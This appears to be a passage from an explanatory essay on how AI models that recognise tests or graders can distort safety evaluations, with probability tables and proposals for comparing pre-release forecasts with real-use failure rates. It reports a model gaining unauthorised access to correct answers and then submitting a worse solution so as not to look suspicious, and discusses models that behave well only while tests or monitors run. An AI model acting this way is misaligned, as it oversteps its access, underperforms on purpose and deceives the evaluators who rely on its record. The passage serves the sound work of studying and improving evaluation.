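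Recognising a grader has clearly changed what some models do, though it need not. When Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell. In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

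Testing directly whether a model favours its grader may not work either. Højmark's team gave GPT-5.5 a task in which the grader's preferred code style differed from the user's. The model treated the conflict as a test and chose the user's style. The team therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

### One cause behind every pass

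A model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested can pass every kind of test for that reason, even if the tests use different requests, languages and graders. All the tests in the record would then miss how the model behaves when it does not detect a test.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 45% chance that the model is robust and never fails, a 45% chance that it has an ordinary flaw and fails on 1% of requests, and a 10% chance that it behaves safely only when it recognises a test. The second row of the table shows what the evaluator should believe if a model of the third kind recognises every test.

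| | Robust | Ordinary flaw | Behaves only in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| After 500 passes, if it recognises every test | 81% | 0.5% | 18% |
| After 5,000 passes, if it recognises every test | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| After 5,000 passes, if it mistakes one test in ten for real use | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% |

The passes all but rule out an ordinary flaw, but the probability that the model behaves well only in tests rises from 10% to 18% and stays there.

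The last row shows that tests can expose such a model without fooling it every time. If the model fails on 1% of the requests it believes are real and mistakes one test in ten for real use, it will fail about one test in 1,000, and 5,000 tests will probably expose it. Making even a minority of tests hard to distinguish from ordinary use can therefore help more than adding thousands of obvious ones. This won't work if the model misbehaves only in situations testers never imitate, such as when it believes nobody can correct it.

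A clean record after release could have the same weakness. Højmark's team count the programs that monitor a model in use as "graders". A model that aims to satisfy those monitors may behave well while they are running, and its record will then be little evidence of how it would behave without them.

### Data that would test the predictions

Forecasts made before a model's release would help to check estimates of rare failures. They could also show how well the rest of its passing record predicts its behaviour in use.

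| Before release | After release | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast failure rate for each kind of request, with an upper bound | Failures in a random sample of real conversations, marked by the same graders | Whether test scores predict ordinary use |
| The hours that red-teamers spent without breaking the safeguards | The time and effort outsiders need to break them | Whether red-teaming predicts resistance to attack |
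| The share of planted failures that the monitoring catches | The number of failures it reports | How many real failures the developer is missing |
| How often the model fails when it does and doesn't suspect a test | The same two rates in real conversations | Whether recognising tests makes scores too good |

The forecasts have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Anthropic's 0.47% failure rate for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai implies about 47 failures in 10,000 harmful requests of the same kind. If 10,000 such requests from real use produced 94 failures, the test would have understated the rate by half. To collect that sample, the developer would have to screen about 10 million conversations if one in 1,000 contained such a request.

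As with driverless cars, readers would need the number of conversations as well as the number of failures. Developers should also describe each kind of failure separately, since refusing a harmless question and helping to build a weapon have very different consequences.

A single release can't show whether the forecasts are reliable. If developers published 40 independent 95% upper bounds, about two of the actual rates should turn out higher than their bounds. If six or more did, the bounds would probably be too optimistic, because sound bounds would produce that many misses only about 1.4% of the time. Separate forecasts for different kinds of request could provide many comparisons from each release, although one training mistake might make several of them wrong together.

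Selection would still be a problem, because developers usually release only the models that pass. If every released model scores above 99%, the scores vary too little to show whether higher ones predict fewer failures. Developers could add to the data older models that remain in use, and small trial releases of versions that scored slightly worse but pose little risk. They should also keep models like the withdrawn GPT-4o update, since removing the failures would make any test look like a good predictor.
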